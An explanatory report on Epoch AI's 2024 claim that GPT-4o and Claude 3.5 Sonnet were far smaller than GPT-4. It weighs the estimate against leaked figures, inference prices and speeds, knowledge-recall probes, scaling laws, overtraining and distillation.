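# Epoch AI's 2024 claim that frontier language models had become smaller, and what later evidence showed

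## Growth in model size up to GPT-4 and the forecasts built on it

Ege Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, argued that the best language models of the day were probably close to ten times smaller than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023. Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in artificial intelligence, estimated that OpenAI's newer GPT-4o had around 200 billion parameters and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet around 400 billion. GPT-4 reportedly had 1.8 trillion.

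### Parameters, tokens and training compute

A language model is a program that continues text. It reads and writes in tokens, which are often only parts of words, and at each step it calculates how likely every possible next token is. The adjustable numbers in that calculation are called parameters, and a model's size is the number of parameters it has. During training, the model predicts the next token across an enormous body of text, and an algorithm repeatedly makes small adjustments to the parameters to improve the predictions.

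A dense model, such as GPT-4's predecessor GPT-3, uses all its parameters for every token. In a mixture-of-experts model, much of the model consists of parallel parts called experts, and a small gating network picks a few of them for each token. The model's total parameters are all those it stores, and they determine how much memory it needs. Its active parameters are those it uses for a single token, and they determine how much arithmetic that token requires. "Size" below means total parameters unless otherwise specified.

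Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that a developer spends on training. A standard approximation is:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations per active parameter for each training token. Processing the token takes one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more operations. Total parameters do not appear in the formula. Because these operations are repeated for every token, a developer can use far more computation in training without building a larger model, by training on more text.

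### The series from GPT-1 to GPT-4

OpenAI's GPT models are the usual reference for growth in model size. Romero (2023) wrote in *Size Doesn't Matter* that people had begun calling the steady rise in parameter counts a Moore's law for language models, after the rule of thumb about the doubling of transistors on chips.

| Model | Release | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | June 2018 | 117 million |
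| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 1.5 billion |
| GPT-3 | mid-2020 | 175 billion |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 1.8 trillion (reported, never confirmed) |

Growth was much less steady than the nickname implies. The parameter count grew about 1,500-fold in the two years from GPT-1 to GPT-3 (Erdil rounds this to 1,000), or nearly fortyfold a year. It then grew about tenfold in the two years and nine months from GPT-3 to GPT-4, or 2.3-fold a year. If the GPT-4 figure is right, growth had already slowed sharply before anyone suggested it had reversed.

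Every comparison with GPT-4 depends on that figure, so it needs some care. OpenAI had published the sizes of the first three GPT models. It left the parameter count, architecture and training compute out of its technical report on GPT-4, citing competition and safety, according to *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a review of the series.

Outsiders guessed at GPT-4's size. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) estimated roughly 17 trillion parameters, assuming that GPT-4 followed the scaling laws (formulas that relate a model's performance to its size and training data) that OpenAI researchers had measured in 2020. The news site Semafor reported one trillion. According to The Decoder's April 2023 article *Large language models*, Semafor journalist Reed Albergotti would not comment on where the number came from, and no other source had confirmed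 it.

The 1.8 trillion figure emerged that summer. On 20 June 2023 George Hotz, founder of the self-driving company Comma.ai, said that GPT-4 combined eight models of 220 billion parameters each, or 1.76 trillion in total. Soumith Chintala of Meta, a co-founder of the machine-learning software PyTorch, backed the claim later that day, as the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge reported. Three weeks later Patel and Wong (2023) published a longer account for the analysis firm SemiAnalysis, *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, which they said drew on many sources. Its details soon leaked onto Twitter and the text-sharing site Pastebin. The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023) lists about 1.8 trillion parameters in all, 16 experts of about 111 billion each, with two in use at a time, and about 13 trillion training tokens.

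The two accounts agree on the total to within a few per cent, but not on the number of experts. They may not be independent. Chintala wrote that he might have "heard the same" and supposed that people were passing such information around, so both accounts could come from one rumour. In March 2024 Jensen Huang, the head of the chip-maker Nvidia, referred in a keynote to a "GPT-MoE" of 1.8 trillion parameters. Many listeners took this to be GPT-4, as Windows Report's *The 1.8T (trillion) parameters GPT-MoE might be GPT-4* (2024) describes. Nvidia supplies the chips, so Huang could well have known the size, but the number had been public for eight months by then and he did not say the model was GPT-4. The figure is a leak that OpenAI has never confirmed, but it is the best available and much better founded than the 17 trillion.

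The leaked details also imply that total parameters grew tenfold from GPT-3 to GPT-4, while the number used on each token grew by perhaps a third or a half. GPT-3 was dense, so it used all 175 billion parameters on every token. GPT-4 reportedly used two experts of 111 billion each, or 222 billion parameters, plus those shared by all tokens. With 222 billion active parameters and 13 trillion tokens, the formula gives about 1.7 × 10^25 operations of training compute.

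### Continuing the trend to December 2024

Erdil's comparison is partly with GPT-4 itself and partly with the models that would have existed if growth had gone on. The second comparison takes the pace from GPT-3 to GPT-4, tenfold in 33 months, and applies it to the 21 months between GPT-4's release and the article:

1.8 trillion × 10^(21/33) ≈ 7.8 trillion

Erdil rounds 7.8 trillion parameters up to "close to 10 trillion", but also describes this as around four times the size of GPT-4, which fits 7.8 trillion better. The 400 billion figure for the larger of the two newer models falls short of 7.8 trillion by a factor of about 20.

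This extrapolation uses only two points, GPT-3 and GPT-4, and the GPT-4 figure comes from a leak. With Semafor's figure of one trillion parameters for GPT-4, the same method gives only about 3 trillion for December 2024. The choice of starting point matters even more. Measured from GPT-1 instead of GPT-3, the trend would have led to more than 60 trillion, so Erdil picked the more cautious baseline. From either baseline, the trend leads to models several times larger than GPT-4. The forecasts are needed to show whether anyone seriously expected such models.

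### What earlier forecasters expected

The most detailed forecast is *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021), an imagined history of the following five years, written one year at a time, with each year conditional on the last. Daniel Kokotajlo, then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, published it in August 2021, when GPT-3 was a year old. In this history, the biggest models of 2023 have about half a trillion parameters, cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, and are proving hard to enlarge. In 2024, nothing "substantially bigger" appears. Companies spend their money on refining existing models and on distillation, which means training a smaller model to imitate a larger one.

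The story predicted the pause remarkably well, although it described only a halt in growth, not a decline in size. If the GPT-4 leak is right, its figure of half a trillion parameters was also too low by a factor of more than three. The story's entry for 2025 already describes models with "trillions of parameters", even though nothing much larger than half a trillion had come out in the story by the end of 2024. Five years later, Kokotajlo told the journalist Clara Collier that he got the trillions by looking at work by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who had forecast the computing power available for AI, noticing how fast models had grown, and extrapolating (Collier 2026, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*). The forecast therefore combined a judgement that growth would stall with a trend line that assumed it would continue. When Collier suggested that developers had trained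 some bigger models in 2024 despite a shift towards efficiency, Kokotajlo agreed.

Epoch AI's 2021 study *Parameter Counts in Machine Learning* found that growth in model size had stayed fairly stable through the arrival of deep learning around 2011. *Machine Learning Model Sizes and the Parameter Gap* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) examined 238 notable models and found that growth had accelerated sharply from 2018. A single trend through all the models since then rose roughly eightfold a year (0.9 orders of magnitude). Extrapolating from GPT-4 at that rate would have predicted a model of nearly 70 trillion parameters by December 2024.

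But Villalobos and colleagues doubted that a single trend described the data. Their models fell into two clusters, one below 20 billion parameters and one above 70 billion, with very few in between. The smaller models were growing by about half an order of magnitude a year. The best-fitting line for the 27 large ones was flat and explained none of the variation. The large language models seemed to be getting smaller, but only because a couple of early mixture-of-experts models had very high total parameter counts. Without those models, the line was flat.

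This is the closest thing to an early measurement of what Erdil later described, and it dates from eight months before GPT-4. It is weak evidence because the sample was small and covered only about two years, and GPT-4 then came in near the very top of its range. Villalobos and colleagues raised a halt in growth only as a possibility, remarking that models beyond trillions of parameters might be hard to build because computers lack the memory to hold them.

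They also considered whether the cost of inference, meaning running a trained model to answer requests, might have led developers to avoid certain model sizes. They cited an estimate that inference accounted for about 90 per cent of all machine-learning computation. Yet they gave the idea little weight, because published papers rarely described how developers ran their models, and some groups that wanted wide access had released very large ones anyway. That was a fair reading in 2022, before ChatGPT was released.

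### Forecasts of size and forecasts of compute

Erdil claimed that frontier models' parameter counts had fallen, not that AI scaling had stopped. Some forecasts from these years would be unlikely to hold if scaling had stopped, but a forecast of training compute can come true while parameter counts fall.

A dense model with 200 billion parameters, one ninth of GPT-4's leaked count, would need about 1.6 × 10^25 operations to train on the same 13 trillion tokens. The leaked figures imply nearly the same total for GPT-4. Training the smaller model on three times as much text would take far more compute than GPT-4 did.

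Kokotajlo's story also includes a forecast about compute, that the largest training run up to 2024 would use something like 5 × 10^25 operations, about three times the GPT-4 figure. Falling parameter counts do not bear on this forecast, or on Patel and Wong's prediction that several companies would, within a few years, train models on supercomputers worth over a hundred billion dollars. That prediction is about spending, and the machines could be used to train either modest models on vast amounts of text or enormous models on less. Epoch's claim does contradict the "trillions of parameters" of Kokotajlo's 2025, if one reads it as a steady climb, and any forecast that directly continues the GPT series.

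### Early remarks that growth was ending

Some people in the industry had doubts about ever-larger models before GPT-4 came out. In January 2023, Dylan Patel argued at SemiAnalysis that dense models were approaching a practical limit because of the cost of training them. Six months later, Patel and Wong argued that the limit came from inference instead. A dense model must load every parameter from memory to produce one token. They calculated that a server with eight of Nvidia's best chips could not run a dense model of one trillion parameters at 33 tokens a second, the speed they thought necessary to keep up with the fastest readers. They put the ceiling for such a server at around 300 billion parameters. This ceiling did not apply to the total size of a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, so total size could keep rising.

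The remark that drew most attention came from Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. At an MIT event in April 2023, a month after GPT-4's release, he declared "the end of the era where it's gonna be these giant models", as Meyer (2023) reported in *Fortune*. He compared the race for parameters to chip-makers' race in the 1990s and 2000s for clock speed, which buyers eventually stopped caring about. Aidan Gomez, who ran the rival company Cohere, read the remark as a technical observation and told VentureBeat that "we may have made models larger than necessary".

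With hindsight, this looks like an announcement of what OpenAI was about to do. But the same VentureBeat article also quotes Altman's hedge that "maybe parameter count will trend up for sure", and a few weeks later Altman seems to have taken back much of the original remark. *OpenAI's plans according to Sam Altman* (Habib, 2023), a post that Raza Habib's company Humanloop later withdrew, describes a meeting between Altman and about twenty developers. According to the post, headlines about the end of giant models had misrepresented the remark, and OpenAI would keep trying to make its models bigger. They would probably "double or triple in size each year".

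Habib presents this as a slowdown, which it was compared with the growth from GPT-1 to GPT-3, but not compared with the growth from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which was a factor of 2.3 a year. Doubling every year from 1.8 trillion parameters gives about 6 trillion by December 2024, and tripling gives about 12 trillion. Erdil's extrapolation of 7.8 trillion falls between them, so it is close to what the head of OpenAI actually expected in May 2023, if Habib reported the meeting correctly.

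By the summer of 2024, the discussion had shifted to why models needed to be large. In a July comment reproduced by Willison (2024), Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, blamed wasteful training. He thought that training in effect made models memorise the internet, including very obscure facts. Because the training text mixed examples of good thinking with all that knowledge, he thought models had to grow before they could shrink. By Erdil's estimates, they had already begun to shrink with GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June.

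## How large GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were

OpenAI and Anthropic have not published the sizes of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Erdil inferred them from the performance of smaller models whose sizes are public, the prices and speeds at which the two companies sold access to their models, and a calculation of what GPT-4 and scaled-down copies of it would cost to run.

### Small models that outperformed GPT-4

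Some developers publish their models' parameters, so anyone can download and count them. The two best of these open-weight models in December 2024 were Mistral Large 2, with 123 billion parameters, and Meta's Llama 3.3, with 70 billion. Erdil took this ranking from Artificial Analysis, a firm that combines many benchmark scores into one index. Both models are dense, and both did better overall than the original GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic's previous flagship.

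By late 2024 a developer could beat GPT-4 on benchmarks with 123 billion parameters, less than a tenth of GPT-4's reported count. That makes it plausible that OpenAI and Anthropic had shrunk their models, but it is not evidence that they had. A company that could do this could presumably build a better model with a trillion parameters, if it was willing to pay to run it.

### Prices and speeds

Erdil compared what OpenAI and Anthropic charged developers per output token in December 2024 with how fast each user received the tokens, looking only at short requests.

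| Model | Price per million output tokens | Output tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | $60 | not given |
| GPT-4 Turbo | $30 | at most about 55 |
| GPT-4o (November 2024 version) | $10 | 100–150 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $15 | about 60 |

GPT-4o cost a sixth as much as GPT-4 and ran two to three times as fast as GPT-4 Turbo, the cheaper version released between them. Erdil concluded that GPT-4o was probably much smaller.

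### Why larger models are slower and cost more

Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, worked out the link between size, speed and cost in detail. To produce a token, a chip has to fetch the model's parameters from its memory and do arithmetic with them. In the simplest case, a dense model on one chip, the time per token is whichever of these is longer:

reading time = bytes per parameter × parameters ÷ bytes the chip reads per second

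arithmetic time = 2 × parameters × requests served at once ÷ operations per second

Nvidia's H100 chip can read about 3.3 trillion bytes a second and perform about 10^15 operations a second. A model with 8 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 16 gigabytes. Reading it takes nearly 5 milliseconds for each token, which limits each user to about 200 tokens a second. The arithmetic for one request takes 16 microseconds, so the chip can serve about 300 requests from the same read before the arithmetic becomes the slower step. Sharing each read among many requests makes inference cheap. Both times grow in proportion to the number of parameters, so on the same chip a model twice the size is half as fast and costs twice as much per token.

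Large models do not fit on one chip. The H200, a later version of the H100, has 141 gigabytes of memory. At one byte per parameter, GPT-4's reported 1.8 trillion parameters would need 13 H200s, and a model with 225 billion parameters would need two. Spreading a model over more chips makes reading the parameters faster, because each chip reads only its own share. But the chips then have to exchange results several times in every layer, and each exchange adds a delay, so past a certain number, extra chips make the model slower.

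Erdil used this trade-off to derive a rule of thumb that the top speed of a dense model falls with the square root of its size. Google's PaLM models fit the rule closely. Their best times per token were 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds at 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters.

### How Erdil arrived at 200 and 400 billion

For the December 2024 article, Erdil used an internal Epoch model that plotted cost against speed for GPT-4 and scaled-down versions of it, on H200s costing $3 an hour. To run comfortably above 100 tokens a second, a language model had to be much smaller than GPT-4. Allowing for some markup over the cost of the chips, Erdil put GPT-4o at about an eighth of GPT-4's size, or 225 billion parameters. Erdil rounded this to 200 billion and said it could easily be wrong by a factor of two, which gives a range of about 100 to 400 billion.

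Claude 3.5 Sonnet was slower and more expensive than GPT-4o, which suggested that it was larger. Erdil thought that a very well optimised system might run even the original GPT-4 at Sonnet's speed and price, but without making a profit. Anthropic probably charged well above its costs, so Sonnet was probably smaller than the original GPT-4. Sonnet also kept its speed when users gave it 100,000 tokens to read. Erdil guessed that it had 400 billion parameters.

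Erdil described both models as about an order of magnitude smaller than GPT-4. That is fair for GPT-4o, since 200 billion parameters is a ninefold reduction, but 400 billion for Sonnet is only a 4.5-fold reduction.

### What prices and speeds leave open

GPT-4o was almost certainly much less demanding to run than GPT-4. In Erdil's 2025 calculations, GPT-4 can generate at most 106 tokens a second on H100s, and only by using 460 chips regardless of cost. OpenAI sold GPT-4o at that speed or faster for $10 per million tokens.

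Turning that into a parameter count is much harder, because several unknown factors affect cost as much as size does. One is the number of bits used to store each parameter. Erdil calculated that Llama 3 70B costs $0.70 per million tokens with 16-bit parameters and $0.23 with 4-bit ones, and runs about 50% faster with the latter. Another is speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them in one pass. This raised the calculated speed of Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest dense model, from 35 to 71 tokens a second and its cost by only about an eighth. OpenAI could have introduced either technique between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

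The markup is also unknown, and any estimate of Sonnet's size from its price depends heavily on it. Running GPT-4 at 61 tokens a second costs $4.53 per million tokens by Erdil's 2025 figures, which assume H100s at $2 an hour and speculative decoding. Sonnet ran at the same speed and sold for more than three times that amount, so Anthropic could have sold a model as large as GPT-4 at a healthy profit. Llama 3.1 405B runs at that speed for $1.31 per million tokens. Sonnet's price therefore fits a 1.8-trillion-parameter mixture of experts if Anthropic charged about three times its chip costs, or a dense model of 400 billion parameters if it charged about eleven times.

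Sonnet's steady speed on long inputs does not prove that it was small either. To write each token, a model has to read the data it has stored about all the earlier tokens. With 100,000 tokens of input, Mistral Large 2 has to read 36 gigabytes of this data per output token, which alone costs about $6 per million output tokens. A smaller model leaves more capacity for this work, but so does storing the data more compactly. The Chinese company DeepSeek found a way to store it in about a sixth as much memory per token as Mistral's model uses.

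The biggest weakness in the estimate for GPT-4o is that Erdil's scaled-down versions of GPT-4 all kept GPT-4's reported ratio of active to total parameters. Counting the parameters shared by all tokens, that is about 270 billion out of 1.8 trillion, or 15%. Developers can choose a different ratio. DeepSeek-V3, which came out two weeks after Erdil's article, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, or about 5.5%. Erdil calculated in 2025 that it runs at 116 tokens a second, within GPT-4o's range, at a cost of $1.10 per million tokens, about a ninth of GPT-4o's price.

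An eighth-size GPT-4 would use around 34 billion parameters per token, almost as many as DeepSeek-V3, although DeepSeek-V3 has three times as many parameters in total. The additional experts take up memory, but a company with many users can spread them over many chips and keep them all busy. Erdil's setup for DeepSeek-V3 uses 54 chips and serves 247 requests at a time. GPT-4o could have been built the same way, and customers would have seen much the same price and speed.

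Input prices suggest a much smaller reduction. A model can process all its input tokens in parallel, so their cost depends mainly on the amount of arithmetic, which depends on the number of active parameters. In late 2024, GPT-4o cost $2.50 per million input tokens, while hosting companies charged about $3.50 for Llama 3.1 405B. If price is proportional to active parameters, GPT-4o had about 290 billion of them, roughly as many as GPT-4. This estimate is probably too high, because OpenAI's markup was probably larger. Only OpenAI and its partners could sell GPT-4o, while the companies hosting Llama compete on price to sell the same model. GPT-4o's speed is also evidence for a lower figure, since even Llama 3.1 405B reaches at most 122 tokens a second in Erdil's calculations. Still, the two methods use the same company's price list and give estimates of active parameters that differ more than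 eightfold, which suggests that a factor of two is too narrow a margin for error.

### Estimating size from obscure facts

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) estimates a model's size from how many obscure facts it can recall, a method that does not depend on prices or hardware. A model cannot work out the year a small town in Maine was founded the way it can work out a sum. It must store the year in its parameters, which have limited capacity. Controlled experiments in *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2025; a different Li) found that language models can store about two bits of knowledge per parameter.

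Li's test has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of difficulty, sorted by which of six increasingly capable reference models could answer them. The easiest tier includes a question about the capital of Norway, and the hardest includes one about which country a mountain called Tadekho Hill is in (Canada). Many of the harder questions are about the founding years of obscure institutions or the work of little-known computer scientists. A model's accuracy is its average score across the seven tiers.

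Li then tested 93 open-weight models, ranging from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, and fitted a line:

accuracy = 0.159 × log10(parameters in billions) + 0.242

Each tenfold increase in size adds about 16 percentage points to accuracy, so the formula can be run backwards to estimate a closed model's size from its accuracy. For mixture-of-experts models, total parameters explained 67 per cent of the variation in accuracy and active parameters only 41 per cent, so the test is more sensitive to total parameters, which are hard to infer from prices. The estimates are imprecise, with a 90 per cent band that runs from about a third of the estimate to about three times it (a factor of 3.2 either way). When Li predicted the size of each open model from the other 92, 72 per cent of the predictions were within a factor of two of the actual size.

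The first version of Li's paper gave much more confident numbers, including 9.7 trillion parameters for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Two outside readers, Sturb and LawrenceC, found that the code did not match the paper's description. Li had deducted points for wrong answers, so a model that guessed a lot could score below zero on a hard tier. According to the paper, these negative scores were kept, but the code set them to zero. This mostly raised the scores of small models, which guess more, and so flattened the fitted line. On a flatter line, a given gain in accuracy corresponds to a larger gain in size, so the estimates for the best models rose sharply.

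Sturb and LawrenceC also flagged 131 questions as ambiguous or wrong, many of them about people who share a name with another researcher. With both problems corrected, they estimated that GPT-5.5 had about 1.5 trillion parameters. Li accepted the criticism, stopped deducting points for wrong answers and removed 89 questions. The revised paper gives 4.7 trillion for GPT-5.5, with a range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. Li's estimate for GPT-4o also fell, from 720 billion in the first version to about 390 billion on the revised line.

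### What the test implies for GPT-4o

The sizes in this table are arithmetic from the accuracies and fitted line in Li's revised paper.

| Model | Accuracy | Implied size | 90% band | Size from other sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 68.6% | 620 billion | 190 billion–2.0 trillion | 1.8 trillion (reported) |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 72.2% | 1.0 trillion | 330 billion–3.3 trillion | unknown |
| GPT-4o | 65.4% | 390 billion | 120 billion–1.2 trillion | 200 billion (Erdil's estimate) |
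| DeepSeek-V3 | 68.8% | 640 billion | 200 billion–2.0 trillion | 671 billion (published) |

By this measure, GPT-4 is 1.6 times as large as GPT-4o, whereas Erdil's figure was nine times. If the errors in the two models' size estimates are independent, the 90 per cent interval for this ratio runs from about 0.3 to 8, which just excludes Erdil's figure.

The GPT-4 estimate is the weak point in the comparison, at only a third of the model's reported size. The leaked figure may be too high, or GPT-4 may not have used all its capacity to store facts. It reportedly trained on only about seven tokens per parameter, and a rare fact must appear repeatedly in the training data for a model to store it. GPT-4 Turbo supports the second explanation. OpenAI sold it for half the price of GPT-4, so it is unlikely to have been larger, yet it stored more facts. If GPT-4 had unused capacity, its score understates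 its size, and the ratio of 1.6 understates how much OpenAI shrank its models.

Models of known size make a better comparison. The open-weight models that scored within one point of GPT-4o on Li's questions range from 197 billion parameters (Step-3.5-Flash, from the Chinese company StepFun) to 671 billion (DeepSeek-V3.2). Erdil's estimate of 200 billion is at the bottom of that range. Mistral's 123-billion-parameter model and Llama 3.3 70B, which beat GPT-4 on benchmarks, scored only 56 and 57 per cent. GPT-4o did about as well as they did on benchmarks but had far more stored knowledge, so it was probably much larger than either. A few hundred billion parameters fits the prices, speeds and factual recall, and 400 billion is at least as plausible as 200 billion.

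There is much less evidence about the size of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because Li's results do not include it. The results for its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, show that a single estimate is weak evidence. The model's accuracy implies about 1.1 trillion parameters when it answers directly and about 225 billion when it reasons first, although the parameters are the same in both modes. Li attributes most of the drop to the model declining to answer more often, which counts the same as not knowing.

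A more direct method may eventually help to estimate these models' sizes. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates a model's size from the probabilities it assigns to its own output and from how long it takes to start answering. On open models with more than three billion parameters, the estimates were wrong by about 53 per cent on average. That would be accurate enough to distinguish a Sonnet of 400 billion parameters from one of 1.8 trillion. But the method needs more than 200 billion tokens for models of this kind, which would cost about $3 million at Sonnet's output price.

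## Why developers trained smaller models, and what Erdil predicted next

Erdil gave four reasons why frontier models had shrunk: developers had switched to a different scaling law, demand for AI products had surged, models had begun to reason at length before answering, and developers were training on more text written by other models. The change in scaling law came first, and the effect of demand is hard to understand without it.

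### From the Kaplan to the Chinchilla scaling law

With a fixed amount of training compute, a developer can train a large model on little text or a small model on a lot. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured which split gives the best next-token predictions. They found that the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.73, and the best amount of training text as compute to the power 0.27. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models at DeepMind and found that both powers are about 0.5.

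| With 100 times the compute | Parameters | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan | × 29 | × 3.5 |
| Chinchilla | × 10 | × 10 |

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the disagreement partly on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers normally lower it during a run. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for every run, so models they measured partway through still had a high learning rate. Those models looked worse than they would have if their runs had been planned to end there. Many of the models were also tiny, with fewer than 100 million parameters.

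To test the new law, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about as much compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on exam questions in 57 subjects, compared with 60.0% for Gopher. The usual rule of thumb from this work is 20 training tokens per parameter.

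The switch could shrink models only once. It lowered the best model size for a given amount of compute, but the best size still grows with compute, though more slowly than before. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post from February 2026, describes the switch as the correction of a single mistake. It suggests the mistake lasted two years because it mattered little until training runs became huge, and because finding it took many expensive runs.

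The switch is a weak explanation for what happened after GPT-4, because Hoffmann and colleagues published their law a year before OpenAI released that model. According to the leaked figures, GPT-4 trained on about 48 tokens per active parameter, already more than twice the Chinchilla ratio, while GPT-3 trained on fewer than two. The new law helps explain why the trend from GPT-3 was a poor guide to later sizes, but not why GPT-4o was smaller than GPT-4.

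It does show that a dense model did not need anywhere near 1.8 trillion parameters. GPT-4's leaked figures, including the parameters shared by all tokens, give about 2.1 × 10^25 operations of training compute. Hoffmann and colleagues' estimates imply that the best dense model for that much compute has about 400 billion parameters, the same as Erdil's figure for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

### Demand and overtraining

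Both scaling laws consider only the cost of training. Running a dense model takes only about two operations per parameter for each token, against six in training. Over the model's lifetime:

total compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens + 2 × parameters × tokens processed in use

Running the model therefore takes more compute than training it once it has processed three times as many tokens as it trained on, which for GPT-4 would be about 39 trillion. A smaller model takes less compute per token, both to train and to run. It needs more training tokens to reach the same quality, but those add only to the training compute. Training a model on more tokens than the scaling law recommends, to make it cheaper to run, is called overtraining.

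In *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024) calculated when training a smaller model on more text reduces total compute. In one example, a developer plans a 13-billion-parameter model and expects it to process 2 trillion tokens. A 7-billion-parameter model of the same quality would need about 0.7 × 10^22 more operations to train but 2.4 × 10^22 fewer in use, which cuts total compute by 17%. To match a 30-billion-parameter Chinchilla-style model that will process 10 trillion tokens, the best choice is a 13.6-billion-parameter model trained on 2.84 times as much text. If a model will get little use, the Chinchilla size is still about right.

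Sardana and colleagues also trained 47 models, with up to 6 billion parameters, and found that more text kept helping as far as they tested. Their smallest model was still improving at 10,000 tokens per parameter. But the gains were smaller than a scaling law fitted to ordinary training runs would predict, so overtraining is somewhat less worthwhile than the calculations suggest.

To make this calculation, a developer has to guess demand before training starts. This fits Erdil's account, in which the surge in demand after ChatGPT and GPT-4 probably far exceeded what companies had expected. They could make their next models smaller, but it was too late to resize the ones they had already trained.

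Erdil's example of overtraining is Meta's Llama series. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Llama 2*, give 2 trillion training tokens for the version with 70 billion parameters. For the Llama 3 model of the same size, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives about 15 trillion:

Llama 2: 6 × 70 billion × 2 trillion = 8.4 × 10^23 operations

Llama 3: 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10^24 operations

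In Erdil's example, training compute rose 7.5-fold with no change in size. But over the same generation, Meta's largest model grew nearly sixfold, to 405 billion parameters, and used almost 50 times as much compute as the largest Llama 2. Meta chose that size because it was near the optimum according to its scaling laws, and overtrained only the smaller models.

Overtraining did become common. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that training tokens per active parameter grew 3.1-fold a year from 2022 to 2025, and that recent models had reached about 20 times the Chinchilla ratio. The ratio can be much lower when all of a model's parameters are counted. In Epoch AI's data, DeepSeek-V3 trained on 400 tokens per active parameter but only 22 per total parameter. Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot, trained on 484 per active parameter and 15.5 per total parameter.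 High demand is a strong reason to use fewer parameters for each token, but a developer can do that with a mixture of experts without making the whole model smaller.

### Distillation

Distillation is another way to improve a small model's performance. In its simplest form, a large model writes text and the small model trains on it. A developer with full access to the large model can also train the small one to match the probabilities the large one gives to every possible next token. These probabilities contain more information than a single token of text.

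Erdil thought that OpenAI had probably distilled GPT-4o from a larger model, and that Anthropic had probably done the same with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO addresses Claude Sonnet rumors and puts Deepseek progress in perspective* described a rumour that Anthropic had trained Sonnet on text from Claude 3.5 Opus, a larger model it had not released. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied this in January 2025 in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He wrote that Sonnet was a "mid-sized model" that cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and that its training had not involved a larger or more expensive model.

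Amodei has an interest in making Anthropic's work look good, but he was in a position to know, and his wording leaves little room for exceptions. Erdil was probably wrong about Sonnet, but his guess about GPT-4o could still be right. Meta was certainly doing something similar at the time, using its 405-billion-parameter model to improve the smaller Llama 3 models. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* proposes that distillation is the main reason the cost of running a model of a given quality has fallen about threefold a year, though its author admits to being far from an expert.

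Distillation requires training a large model first, so if it was common, the models on sale may have shrunk more than the largest models companies trained. Amodei mentions that companies sometimes train larger models that are not yet ready for release.

### Long reasoning and synthetic data

Erdil thought that using test-time compute for long reasoning had led companies such as OpenAI to shrink their models more aggressively, because smaller models are faster and cheaper per token. Before models reasoned at length, a developer could be satisfied with a model that wrote about as fast as people read. But if a model writes ten tokens of hidden reasoning for each token the user sees, then at Sonnet's 60 tokens a second, the user would see only five to six a second. At GPT-4o's price of $10 per million tokens, a million visible tokens would cost $110.

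It probably had little effect on the two models. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024, four months after GPT-4o. The company may have been planning for reasoning models earlier, but in January 2025 Amodei wrote that every company was still spending only a small amount on training models to reason.

Developers had more reason to train smaller models in 2025. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that, for a time, reasoning training improved models about as much as a larger initial training run would, at a tiny fraction of the cost. The newsletter post *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* likewise argues that most frontier models were smaller than GPT-4 because researchers had found cheaper ways to improve them.

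Transformer adds a shortage of chips to Erdil's four causes. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 chips at the start of 2025. A training run of 10^27 operations, nearly 50 times the leaked figure for GPT-4, would have used around half of them for three months, while OpenAI also needed chips to serve its customers.

Synthetic data, which is training text generated by a model, lets developers use more compute without making the model larger. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes six. If a developer has a model write ten versions of a text and trains a model of the same size on the best one, each training token takes 26 operations per parameter instead of six. Compute more than quadruples, while the numbers of parameters and training tokens stay the same. Erdil compared this to AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which generated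 its own training games by playing against itself.

This explains how training compute could keep growing while models did not. It is a weaker reason for models to become smaller, although a small model needs less compute to generate data.

### Why Erdil expected the shrinking to stop

Erdil did not expect models to keep getting smaller. Developers had already switched to the Chinchilla law, and spending on inference would probably grow more slowly than it had just after GPT-4. Some companies had yet to make full use of long reasoning and synthetic data, but Erdil thought there were limits to what very small models could do, even with excellent training data.

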